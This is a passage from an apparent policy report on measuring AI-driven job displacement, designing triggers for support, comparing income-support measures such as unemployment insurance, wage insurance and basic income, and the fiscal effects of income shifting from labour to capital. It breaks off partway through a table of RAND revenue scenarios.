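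Other studies give mixed evidence. Gimbel and her co-authors found that the mix of occupations in the US was broadly stable. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, cites research that found hiring of exposed young workers fell in both the US and Britain, beginning in 2022. This timing weakens the AI explanation, because ChatGPT came out only on November 30 of that year. AI probably explains part of the 19%, but nobody can yet say how much.

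The hiring gap is still a useful early warning, because a firm can leave a vacancy unfilled long before it dismisses anyone. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks the gap monthly. But the gap would be a bad basis for paying benefits, because the data belong to a private company and the researchers have changed their headline method. Earlier versions of the study led with estimates of 13% and 16% that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, while the 19% is a simple comparison. A change of method could therefore have triggered a benefit tied to the figure.

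The fixed group of firms also leaves out new ones, where new kinds of jobs may appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that AI's job losses show up before the jobs it creates. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak so far, because the paper's main estimates are negative for existing employers and positive for later entrants, and neither differs clearly from zero.

### Layoffs

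Figures for first-time claims for US unemployment benefit are published within days of the week they cover. In late November 2026, claims fell to their lowest level in more than 57 years, even though young Americans had, in The Straits Times' words, "virtually been locked out of the labour market". Both can be true because graduates who have not yet been hired usually can't claim.

Layoff notices come even earlier. US law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so a town has time to prepare. But the notices don't cover small firms, gradual cuts or jobs that employers never advertise.

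### The labour share and productivity

The labour share in US business was about 56% in 2024 (Chen 2026, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*). It is a useful indicator because it falls whether workers lose jobs or pay. But it can rise at the start of a recession, because profits often fall before wages do, so an average over at least a year is more useful than any one quarter. Statisticians also have to guess how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for his work and how much is profit on his van and tools. And the labour share has fallen by about 19% since 1960, mostly before modern AI existed.

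Productivity is harder to interpret. US output per hour began to grow faster after 2023, but this was before the boom in AI investment, so the investment cannot have caused it. Weak productivity wouldn't prove that AI had failed, because a firm that spends a year reorganising its offices around new software pays for the work at once and gets the benefit later.

### The size of the AI economy

Official statistics spread AI across industries such as cloud computing and software publishing. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure it as a whole. They imagine that every AI data centre and laboratory stands on an island. The island's "AI GDP" is the value of the AI services it sells and the models it builds, minus what it buys from the rest of the economy to run them.

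To estimate this for the US, they converted the electricity that data centres use into hours of chip time and valued those hours at rental prices. For 2025 they counted $110 billion of computing for training and research and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting $23 billion for power and labour leaves about $251 billion, less than 1% of US national income. The total had grown 145% in a year.

The quality-adjusted estimate of growth is more than 2,600%. It exceeds the unadjusted figure mostly because prices fell. Spending on running AI models rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, while the price of a given level of performance fell about 94%, so each dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. Multiplying the rise in spending by the gain per dollar gives a 39-fold increase in output. But performance is measured by benchmark scores, and a model that scores far better may be only slightly more useful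 to an accounts department. The unadjusted figure is therefore safer for planning, though it also rests on rough assumptions, such as an equal split of computing between training and use.

Korinek and McKelvey want finance ministries to use such figures because a ten-year forecast built on conventional data could badly underestimate the risk to wage tax revenue. If AI GDP kept growing at 145% a year, it would pass a tenth of today's national income in 2028. Growth will probably slow before then, but each year it doesn't is evidence against the scenario in which AI disappoints. The measure can't show whether displaced workers find new jobs.

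| Indicator | When US figures appear | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, ages 25 to 54 | About a week after the month ends | Switching on payments |
| Unemployment | About a week after the month ends | Checking the employment figure |
| Hiring gap for young workers | Monthly, a month or two late | Starting preparations |
| Layoff notices | Up to 60 days before the layoffs | Sending help to particular towns |
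| Labour share | Quarterly, over a month late, then revised | Setting the size of payments |
| Productivity | Quarterly, over a month late, then revised | Background only |
| AI GDP | No official figure; researchers published 2025 estimates in May 2026 | Revenue forecasts |

### What a trigger has to specify

A complete trigger has a threshold, a period for which the indicator must stay beyond it, a measure that then takes effect, a rule for stopping and someone who certifies the figure. The US extended unemployment benefits programme has had all of these since 1970. Under a rule that states may adopt, people who have used up their ordinary benefits can get up to 13 more weeks if the state's unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months. The rate must also be at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. At 8%, the extension can reach 20 weeks.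 Once on, the programme stays on for at least 13 weeks, and the Department of Labor announces each change. Every state also has a trigger based on the share of insured workers drawing benefits.

Comparing unemployment with previous years would be a serious flaw in a plan for AI. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 9% and stays there. Two years later, it is no higher than in the years before, so the extended benefits stop even though just as many people are out of work. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had to let states look back three years instead of two. If displacement could be permanent, the trigger should use a fixed baseline, such as average employment among people aged 25 to 54 from 2023 to 2025.

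Canada adjusts the work requirement for unemployment benefits in steps instead of using a single threshold. Its normal rules require 700 hours of work in the past year where regional unemployment is 6% or less, falling to 420 hours where it is above 13%. An error in the regional rate can therefore change someone's entitlement a little, but it can't switch the whole programme on or off.

The law also needs a rule for missing or disputed figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. That October a government shutdown stopped the household survey, so the bureau never published an unemployment rate for the month. A trigger that required six consecutive months of data could not have been evaluated over any period that included October. Legislators can name a second source in advance and specify that no one will have to repay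 money because of later revisions.

### A tax for a depression

Michael Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposed a trigger for a tax on company shares. He adapted an idea of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had suggested starting such a tax at once and at a low rate. Mills would put it into law now but collect nothing unless a job-disruption index rose to a level that he associates with the Great Depression:

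index = (100 − E) + (U6 − U3) + 2 × (inflation − wage growth) × E/100

E is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. U3 is the official unemployment rate. U6 also counts people who work part-time because they can't find full-time work, and some who have recently stopped looking. The last term rises when wages fail to keep up with prices. Mills sets the normal level at 22.

The tax would start after the index had stayed above 37 for six months, and it could end when the index fell to 33. He estimates that the index peaked at 35 after the 2008 crisis and at nearly 30 in the pandemic. His pandemic estimate looks low, since official figures for April 2020 give roughly 34, but neither crisis would have triggered the tax.

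At 37 the index is 15 points above normal, and Mills multiplies those 15 points by 0.01% to get a quarterly tax of 0.15% of a company's value. The rate would rise with the index to a maximum of 0.49%. Companies could pay in shares or cash, and an independent fund would give 60% of the money to adults and 30% to the government, and keep the rest.

The threshold is very high. If underemployment doubled and wages only kept pace with prices, the index would pass 37 only if fewer than 69% of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs, compared with a normal 80%. About 14 million more people than usual would be out of work. The first payments would also be small. In Mills's main example, the tax starts in 2032, when companies are worth $96 trillion, and raises about $680 billion a year. The portion for adults comes to roughly $1,500 each. Payments reach his headline figure of $13,630 a year only in 2050, after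 company values have grown 7% a year for 25 years.

A published threshold can also change behaviour before the index reaches it. With the index at 36, investors might sell shares to avoid the coming tax and make the crisis worse. Still, a high threshold makes the tax easier to pass, because companies pay nothing in normal times. Cheaper measures, such as longer unemployment benefits, need a lower threshold.

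### False alarms and late starts

Suppose a country has 10 million workers and its unemployment rate moves like this:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Year 2 | 4.8% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Year 3 | 8.0% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 10.4% |

The rise in year 1 is a brief pause in hiring, while the rise from year 2 is lasting displacement. When the trigger switches on, the government pays every unemployed person $1,000 a month for at least two quarters, starting in the next quarter.

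If the threshold is 4.5% for one quarter, payments start in the third quarter of year 1, just as the problem is passing. Two quarters of payments to about 400,000 people cost $2.5 billion. If the threshold is 5.5% for two quarters, the pause in year 1 does not trigger payments, and they start at the end of year 2. If it is 8.5% for two quarters, they start a year later, at the end of year 3, and the unemployed miss about $10 billion of support in the meantime.

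In this example, starting support late once withholds as much money as four false alarms cost. Money paid out in a false alarm isn't all wasted, since it goes to people without jobs. That is a reason to set the thresholds for temporary income support fairly low. Taxes and permanent programmes need higher thresholds, because companies and families make long-term decisions based on these policies.

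Triggers sometimes give false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm designed a rule to start automatic payments when unemployment, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. US unemployment reached that threshold in July 2024, but no recession followed.

### What delay costs

Chen put the cost of delay into a formula:

depth of crisis ∝ max(0, Δs − τ(t − ℓ))

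Δs is the total fall in the labour share, τ is transfers to households as a share of national income, and ℓ is the number of years the government takes to respond to a change in conditions. The crisis is zero only if today's transfers are at least as large as the fall in the labour share so far. If the share is still falling, transfers that match the fall as of an earlier date are too small.

Suppose the labour share falls two percentage points a year and transfers follow with a delay of 18 months. Transfers are then always three points short, or about $900 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. With a delay of six months, the shortfall is $300 billion. Both shortfalls grow if the labour share falls faster.

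Chen simulated rapid AI adoption from a starting labour share of 56%. With transfers of 3% of national income and a delay of more than two years, the labour share fell by more than 40%. With transfers of 10% and a delay of six months, it stayed above 40% of income. This comparison exaggerates the effect of speed, because the faster response was also more than three times as large. But when Chen varied only the delay, the crisis deepened roughly in proportion to it.

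These results depend on several assumptions. Chen assumes that falling sales push firms to replace more workers, which lowers sales again. He also assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 15, so every $100 that moves from wages to profits cuts spending by $70. He acknowledges that studies put owners' spending at 30 to 40 cents, and at 35 cents the cut would be $50. Finally, he assumes that AI creates new work for people too slowly to make up for the jobs it takes. When he varied all the assumptions together in 2,000 runs, new work absorbed the displaced workers in the median run, and about 14% of runs ended in a severe crisis.

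The numbers from Chen's simulations deserve little weight because they don't fit his formula for how fast AI must improve before the fall in the labour share feeds on itself. With his parameter values, the formula gives a threshold of about 44% a year, or more once new jobs are counted, yet in his simulations the labour share collapses towards zero at 20% a year if the government does nothing. The point about delay doesn't depend on those numbers. He estimates that existing automatic stabilisers respond within six months, while new transfers take one to three years to legislate and set up. Passing the law in advance removes most of that difference.

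### Proving that AI cost someone a job

A government might prefer to help only people who lost work to AI, but it is very hard to establish who they are. If a bank buys AI software and then stops hiring junior analysts in a year when interest rates also rose, even its managers may not know how many they would have hired without the software.

Employers' statements are unreliable too. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts that US employers blamed on AI in 2025, out of roughly 1.2 million. Some may have blamed AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Firms have the opposite incentive when they report layoffs to the state. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and reportedly no company answered yes in the first few months.

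Statistics can't settle individual cases either. Chen found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in occupations more exposed to AI. But wages in those occupations had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

A 1962 US law offered help to people who lost jobs to imports, but they had to prove that tariff cuts had caused the imports and that the imports were the major cause of their unemployment. No group of workers qualified until 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974.

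Triggers can instead depend on what happened to people's work and pay. Germany's short-time work scheme normally covers part of lost wages when at least a third of a firm's workers lose more than 10% of their pay. The employer must show that the loss is temporary and unavoidable, but not that a particular technology caused it. A national trigger could work similarly, for example by extending benefits whenever the employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 stayed two percentage points below a fixed baseline for six months.

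A trigger of this kind would also start payments in an ordinary recession, which is reasonable for income support. For measures meant only for an AI transition, such as a new tax on capital, a government could add the condition that output is growing much faster than total wages, since the two fall together in most recessions. A reasonable threshold would be a gap of three percentage points for two years running, such as output growing 4% a year while total wages grow 1%. An oil boom or a wave of offshoring could produce the same gap without AI, but the tax would still fall on the income that was growing.

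## How to support workers who lose their income

Once a trigger activates support, the right kind depends on how many people have lost income and for how long. Unemployment benefit suits someone who will be back at work within a few months, but it runs out too soon for someone whose occupation has disappeared.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes two US scenarios with job losses. In the milder one, employment is 2% lower, with unemployment up one percentage point and labour force participation down one. In the harsher one, employment is 6% lower, with unemployment up two points and participation down four. At least two-thirds of the people who lose work in the harsher scenario have therefore stopped looking for it. Unemployment insurance would pay them nothing, because claimants must search for a job.

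In Anthropic's proposal for the US, Jones and colleagues sort measures into tiers by the degree of disruption, and only the highest tier separates income from work. The table below follows a similar order, from short shocks to lasting ones. The costs are rough calculations for the US. Two of the rows assume 10 million people, which matches the number of jobs that Karger and colleagues attribute to AI in their rapid case.

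| Measure | Who qualifies | Who usually pays | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | People who lose a job after earning enough in it | Employers, through a payroll tax | $35 billion | A normal recent year |
| Wage insurance | People who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | Payroll tax or general budget | $13 billion | 2 million people displaced a year |
| Retraining | Displaced workers who enrol | General budget | $35 billion | 1 million trainees, each with $10,000 in fees and $25,000 in living costs |
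| Short-time work | Staff whose employer cuts their hours | Payroll contributions | $36 billion | 5 million people lose a fifth of a $60,000 wage and get 60% of the loss back |
| Flat allowance | Anyone looking for work | General budget | $130 billion | 10 million people at $250 a week |
| Job guarantee | Anyone who wants a job | General budget | $500 billion | 10 million jobs at $50,000, including supervision and materials |
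| Basic income | Every adult | General budget | $3.2 trillion before extra taxes | 268 million adults at $1,000 a month |

### Unemployment insurance

American states run unemployment insurance under federal rules. They typically replace 40% to 50% of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for at most 26 weeks. Florida, North Carolina and several other states stop after 12 to 14 weeks, according to Latina Lista (2026). Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work* reported that only about one in four unemployed Americans receives benefits, and in some states fewer than 13% do.

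Freelancers and gig workers usually can't claim unemployment benefits, because no employer has paid the tax for them. The think tank Equitable Growth points out that most young graduates can't claim either, because they lack the earnings record. This gap is serious because hiring of young people has fallen, and making benefits more generous wouldn't close it.

Unemployment insurance can also run short of money. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that automation could make downturns deeper and recoveries slower, which would drain the reserves that states build up in good years. Many states' reserves are already low. California borrowed from the federal government to pay benefits during the pandemic and still owed about $20 billion in 2025. The federal government taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay to fund the system, a limit Congress last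 raised in the early 1980s.

Denmark has a stronger version. Firms there can dismiss people fairly easily, but members of an unemployment fund can claim benefits for up to two years. The benefit is 90% of former pay, though a cap leaves an average earner with roughly half, and claimants must take part in job search and training. Many of the funds have close ties to trade unions. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) similarly proposes that American unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with a union. That aim would make the proposal very hard to pass with Republican votes.

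### The Senate bill of October 2026

On 23 October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. It would set national minimum standards for benefits, make benefits last longer in downturns and cover more kinds of worker, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). It would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the insurance system, such as gig workers. The announcement included no cost estimate.

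The draft expands an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). That bill would have required every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and would have covered part-time workers and people who left a job because of harassment or domestic violence. A 2023 version set the allowance at $250 a week, plus $25 for each dependant, and let new entrants to the labour market claim it (Senate Finance Committee, 2023). At $250 a week, half a year of support for a million graduates would cost $6.5 billion.

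Benefits would last 52 weeks, double the usual 26, once unemployment reached 8.5%, CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The increase would be smaller in states that have adopted the optional trigger for extended benefits, which can already add as many as 20 weeks.

The part of the bill written for AI is a programme called Transition Wages, which would support displaced people while they retrain. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) says this support would last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call report of income support for up to two years. Only the longer period would cover a community college course. The programme would also have to identify workers whom AI displaced, which is close to impossible in individual cases. The jobseeker's allowance avoids that problem and would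 probably help more people.

Bills similar to the Senate Democratic bill to expand unemployment insurance have stalled while most Republicans have followed Trump's hands-off approach, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, which summarised a New York Times report. The Democrats' victory in November makes a committee vote on the bill more likely in 2027, but Trump could still veto it.

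### Wage insurance and Litan's plan

Many displaced workers find work again fairly quickly but earn less for years, and wage insurance covers part of that loss. Third Way supports it in its *AI Disruption Plan*, alongside better training, because the think tank expects disruption to be a bigger problem than permanent job loss, according to The Hill. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Robert Litan, presents a costed scheme to protect workers from AI's disruption of the labour market.

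Litan has worked on this kind of insurance for decades. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed a scheme for American workers who lost a full-time job they had held for at least two years. The benefit formula was

yearly payment = ½ × (old wage − new wage), up to $10,000

Payments would stop two years after the job loss. An accountant who earned $80,000 and took a job at $64,000 would receive $8,000 a year. If the new job paid $40,000, half the loss would be $20,000, but she would get only $10,000. The payments would begin only when she started work, so she would have a reason to accept an offer quickly. Kletzer and Litan expected the scheme to cost a few billion dollars a year.

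The same formula would still be cheap. Suppose 2 million Americans a year lose long-held jobs, 60% of them take worse-paid ones, and each of those workers receives an average of $7,000 a year for 18 months. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion. A payroll premium of 0.1%, or about $60 a year for someone who earns $60,000, would cover it. Even if 10 million people were displaced in a year, the cost would be only about $63 billion.

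There is good evidence that wage insurance works. From 2002, a US programme for workers hurt by imports offered it to those aged 50 or over. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. The eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the researchers calculated that extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits covered the cost. A Canadian trial in the 1990s found much smaller effects on employment.

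Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a job. If AI removed most of the work a group of people could do, the scheme would look affordable mainly because few of them could claim.

### Retraining and shorter hours

Almost every American plan includes retraining. RAISE US, a bipartisan non-profit led by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, has more than $500 million for pilots in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah (the Associated Press' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026)). The same article cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate up to 25 million US jobs in five years. If 25 million jobs were lost, $500 million would come to $20 for each one. That is enough to test which programmes work, but governments or employers would have to pay to expand them. *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, a commentary in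 Mint, suggests starting with community colleges, which already teach millions of students.

General retraining has a weak record, but programmes that train people for particular local employers do better. Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found that earnings rose by roughly an eighth to a third. However, these programmes screen applicants carefully, and many of the participants were low-paid workers, not experienced professionals who had lost a good salary.

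Retraining also depends on knowing which jobs will last. A translator who took a programming course in 2022 to escape machine translation would have finished it just as AI began to write code. While AI is improving this fast, short courses for jobs that employers need to fill now are therefore safer than two-year degrees.

Short-time work schemes keep people in the jobs they have. Germany's scheme pays 60% of the net pay a worker loses when the employer cuts hours, or 67% for parents. Almost 6 million people were on it in April 2020, and it worked well then because customers came back. A firm that has installed software to do half its office work can't promise that the hours will return. If the state pays those workers anyway, it delays their search for other work. A short scheme can still give a firm a few months to move staff into new roles.

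### The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The US has already tried to compensate workers for a large economic change. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered people who lost jobs to imports paid retraining, help with moving, and income support that could last more than two years if they trained. It was supposed to help when Chinese imports surged after 1999. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and their co-authors estimated that those imports eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million US jobs by 2011.

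Very little of the government money that reached towns affected by Chinese imports came from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker in a local area, government payments there rose by about $58 per person. TAA provided 23 cents of that, while disability insurance provided about $8, more than thirty times as much. Few people who go onto disability benefits in the US return to work, so the country ended up providing permanent support without having planned to.

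Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) has had mixed results for the workers who received it. Mathematica, a research firm, evaluated the program for the government by matching participants with similar people on unemployment benefits. Four years later, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group, and the firm estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. Only about a third of the trainees were working in the occupation they had trained for.

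A separate study by Benjamin Hyman found much better results for TAA. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, so it was largely luck which of two similar workers got TAA. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end of that time they no longer earned more per year. Hyman's method is probably more reliable, because people who chose TAA in the Mathematica study may have had worse prospects to begin with. In both studies, participants earned less while they trained.

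Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, stopped accepting new applicants in July 2022 after Congress let it lapse. Governments planning for AI can learn from its low take-up. Workers had to file a petition for their workplace and show that trade was to blame, so most people hurt by imports never got help from it.

### When insurance becomes redistribution

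Suppose a country has 10 million workers who earn $55,000 each, and a national income of $1 trillion, so the labour share is 55%. AI displaces 5% of the workers, and the government replaces half their wages. The yearly cost is

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.4% of national income

or $13.75 billion for 500,000 people.

If such a shock lasts one year and comes once a decade, insurance can handle it. A premium of 0.25% of wages, about $140 a year per worker, would cover almost the whole cost over ten years. The premium is fair because nobody knows in advance who will lose a job, and each worker would pay about $1,375 over the decade for a one-in-twenty chance of receiving $27,500.

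If the same 500,000 people never find work again, supporting them for ten years would cost $137.5 billion. The remaining workers would have to pay 2.6% of their wages every year, or about $1,450 each. By the third year or so, everyone would know who pays and who receives. The payments would then be redistribution to a particular group rather than insurance against an unknown risk. That may be right, but voters should decide on it openly.

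A benefit based on past wages becomes harder to defend over time. The state can reasonably pay a displaced lawyer more than a displaced clerk for a year, since she paid higher premiums and has a larger mortgage. But after ten years, it would still be paying them according to jobs that no longer exist, while their children, who never had a chance to hold those jobs, would get nothing.

Benefits become much harder to fund if displacement continues. If another 5% of the original workforce loses work each year and nobody returns, half of all workers are out of work by year ten. The benefits then cost $137.5 billion a year, while the remaining wages total $275 billion, so a payroll tax would have to take 50% of wages. National income could be as high as ever, with most of it going to the owners of capital. The money would have to come from them, which is more a question of taxation than of insurance.

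A sensible rule would be to pay wage-related benefits for up to two years, then move people to support that doesn't depend on their previous earnings. Denmark also has a two-year limit. The choice of two years is a judgement, but it is long enough for most people to find work if there is any.

### Flat allowances and guaranteed jobs

A flat allowance is the simplest form of lasting support. Australia already has one, JobSeeker, which pays the same basic rate whatever the person earned before. Wiltshire and Chang call it "punitively low" and suggest adding time-limited unemployment insurance on top. They also raise the possibility of easier access to pension savings, which people in hardship can normally withdraw only after six months on benefits. Australia eased access in 2020, and people withdrew about A$38 billion. This cost the budget little at first, but those who withdrew money will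 be poorer in old age. A young worker may also have almost nothing to withdraw.

Senator Ruben Gallego wants a New Deal-style public jobs programme for workers affected by automation, according to KJZZ's *Arizona's Sen. Gallego unveils economic plan aimed at wage stagnation* (2026). The largest New Deal jobs programme, the Works Progress Administration, employed more than 3 million people in late 1938. A full job guarantee goes further by requiring the state to offer work to anyone who asks.

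Economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) proposes letting unemployed people choose public employment instead of benefits, for example in the national service programme AmeriCorps. But she considers health insurance the bigger obstacle to long-term support. Most working-age Americans get it through a job, and those who lose the job may have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. This could use up an allowance of $250 a week. Countries that pay for health care through taxes don't have this problem.

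The best recent trial of a job guarantee took place in Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian town. From 2020, every resident who had been unemployed for a year could take a paid job, such as gardening or renovating furniture. Long-term unemployment almost vanished, and participants felt better and had more money. Each place cost about €30,000 a year, roughly what the state estimated it would have spent or lost if the person had stayed unemployed.

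The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl had only about a hundred participants, and finding useful work for 10 million would be much harder. If AI can do most office work, a guarantee would mostly offer physical or caring work, which many displaced office workers wouldn't want or do well. Robots might eventually do this work too. A job guarantee is therefore best when there is still plenty of work that people do well but nobody pays for.

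### Basic income and the cash trials

A basic income gives every adult the same payment, regardless of work or need. Unlike unemployment insurance, it would reach graduates, carers and people who have given up looking for work. The net cost would be lower than the $3.2 trillion in the table, because most people would pay back some or all of their $12,000 in higher taxes. But taxes would still have to rise enormously, and $12,000 would not replace a salary. For the same $3.2 trillion, the government could give 10 million displaced people $320,000 each.

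Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues that the goal should be "economic dignity" for workers and families, not a universal basic income. That goal still leaves room for a basic income, since someone who can't find a job needs money first, even if she would rather work.

Several trials have tested whether people who get cash stop working.

| Trial | Payment | Effect on work |
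|---|---|---|
| US (Texas and Illinois), 2020–23 | $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes | One to two hours a week less |
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people | About six more days of work in a year |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month to 122 people | No clear change in hours |
| Kenya, from 2018 | About $0.75 a day to every adult in selected villages | No fall in total work, with a shift from wages to self-employment |

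The American trial, which the non-profit OpenResearch ran and Sam Altman helped fund, is the most informative for rich countries because it was large and had a control group of 2,000. Excluding the transfers, recipients' income fell by $1,500 to $2,000 a year compared with the control group, depending on the version of the paper. This offset an eighth to a sixth of the $12,000 they received each year. Recipients also searched longer for jobs but did not find better ones.

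These effects are real but modest. However, all the trials were temporary, and people who know the money will stop in three years have good reason to keep their jobs. Participants also didn't pay the taxes that a national scheme would need. And the trials took place in economies that needed workers. If AI greatly reduced the demand for labour, a drop in some people's hours would matter less, because others would want the work.

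Iran has tried something close to a basic income nationwide. In late 2010 it cut fuel and bread subsidies and began paying almost every household a monthly sum, at first worth more than a quarter of the median household's income. Economists found little sign that people worked less. But the law didn't link the payment to prices, and within a few years inflation had eroded most of its value. Any long-term payment needs automatic indexing, preferably to average income if the aim is for recipients to share in AI's gains.

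### Does support slow adjustment or come too early?

Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions idle. Mathematica's results for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and the drop in working hours in the American cash trial partly support them. If benefits let people wait for jobs that will never come back, a temporary shock could become permanent.

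Unemployment benefits can lengthen the time people spend out of work, but the effect appears modest. In Germany, each additional month of available benefits lengthened the average spell out of work by less than a week. In 2020 the US added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which left most recipients with more than they had earned at work. People still took jobs in large numbers, and researchers found that the supplement reduced job-finding much less than earlier studies had predicted. Benefits also let people look for jobs that use their skills instead of taking the first one available, which helps the economy adjust if such jobs exist. Wage insurance avoids much of the disincentive to work, because people must have a job to receive it.

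Other critics think special measures for AI are unnecessary. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that industrial robots lowered US employment between 1990 and 2007 but did not cause mass unemployment, because most people found other work. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention, since AI will affect some workers far more than others. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the labour-backed Economic Policy Institute, calls for better support for people who lose a job for any reason. General support seems better for replacing income, but training is better targeted because it has to suit a particular person and place.

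Income support does not address how firms use AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sets out a broader framework of "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Benefits are buffers in the ordinary sense of the word, and a government that relied on them alone would let employers decide the pace and direction of automation.

AI had not caused major displacement by late 2026, so the simplest objection to these measures is that they are premature. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses does not justify failing to help workers now. This is a good reason to reform the eligibility rules for unemployment insurance, which would help in any recession even if AI progresses less than expected. The case for starting a basic income now is weaker, because a large permanent programme would cost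 a great deal in the many possible futures where most people still have jobs.

Governments can prepare the larger measures without funding them yet. Congress chose a flat $600 supplement in 2020 partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's wage. The supplement overpaid some people, while others waited months for their first payment. A state that replaced its software and collected bank details before mass layoffs could pay people the right amount within weeks, whatever caused the layoffs.

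## How to pay for the state when income moves from labour to capital

A government that had to support millions of displaced workers would need more money just as those workers stopped paying tax on their wages. RAND, an American research institute, calculates that taxes on labour bring in about two-thirds of US federal revenue. Individual income and payroll taxes together bring in 84%, including tax on dividends and capital gains. In 1950 individuals and businesses each paid roughly half.

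Britain relies less on taxing wages than the American federal government does. Income tax and national insurance made up 42% of British revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, and VAT, a tax on consumption, brings in about another sixth. In Germany, income tax and social contributions supply nearly two-thirds of all tax revenue. The comparison with America is rough, because the American figure leaves out states and cities, which rely more on sales and property taxes.

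*How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, estimated how a ten-point fall in the labour share would affect government budgets. Among the large countries, Italy would be worst affected, and its deficit could more than double. It would lose $90 billion a year in revenue and need another $200 billion to replace displaced workers' earnings. France and Germany would do nearly as badly, while Australia and South Korea, which tax capital fairly heavily, would be almost unaffected.

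### Why profits bring in less than wages

Suppose an American firm replaces an employee who earns $60,000 with AI. She and the firm together paid about $14,000 a year in federal income and payroll tax. The firm now saves about $65,000. If all of that became taxable profit, the 21% corporate tax would raise nearly as much as before. But if the firm spends the money on servers, it can write off the full cost at once and owe no corporate tax on it that year. Its shareholders may owe nothing until they sell their shares, and the top rate is then 20%, compared with 37% for wages.

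Something like this is already happening to corporate tax. US corporate tax receipts fell 15.6% in the fiscal year to September 2026, during an investment boom, while individual income tax rose 7.1% and payroll tax 3.6%, according to Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026), a blog post that cites the Congressional Budget Office. Wages were therefore still a healthy tax base. Part of the missing corporate tax should also arrive later, when firms have used up their write-offs.

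The think tank ITIF (2026), which generally favours the technology industry, doubts that AI will destroy the tax base. It calculates that the labour share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year before US revenue fell below the previous year's level. The average decline over the past 73 years was 0.1% a year. But even if revenue didn't fall, it could not keep up with rising pension and health costs unless it grew. ITIF's figures imply that each percentage point drop in the labour share reduces revenue by about $40 billion a year. In the rapid scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, the share falls by about ten points, which would reduce revenue by roughly $400 billion a year in an economy of today's size.

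### RAND's four scenarios

In November 2026 RAND modelled the loss of 10% of employment in four scenarios, which differ in whether the displaced workers find new jobs and in the price of AI. A few dominant companies might charge monopoly prices, or competition and open-weight models might push the price down to the cost of running the systems. RAND describes the scenarios as extreme end points. The changes below are in percentage points of GDP, compared with existing law.

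| Scenario | Price of AI | New jobs? | Labour taxes | Business taxes | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Monopoly | Yes | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Hyperconcentration | Monopoly | No | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
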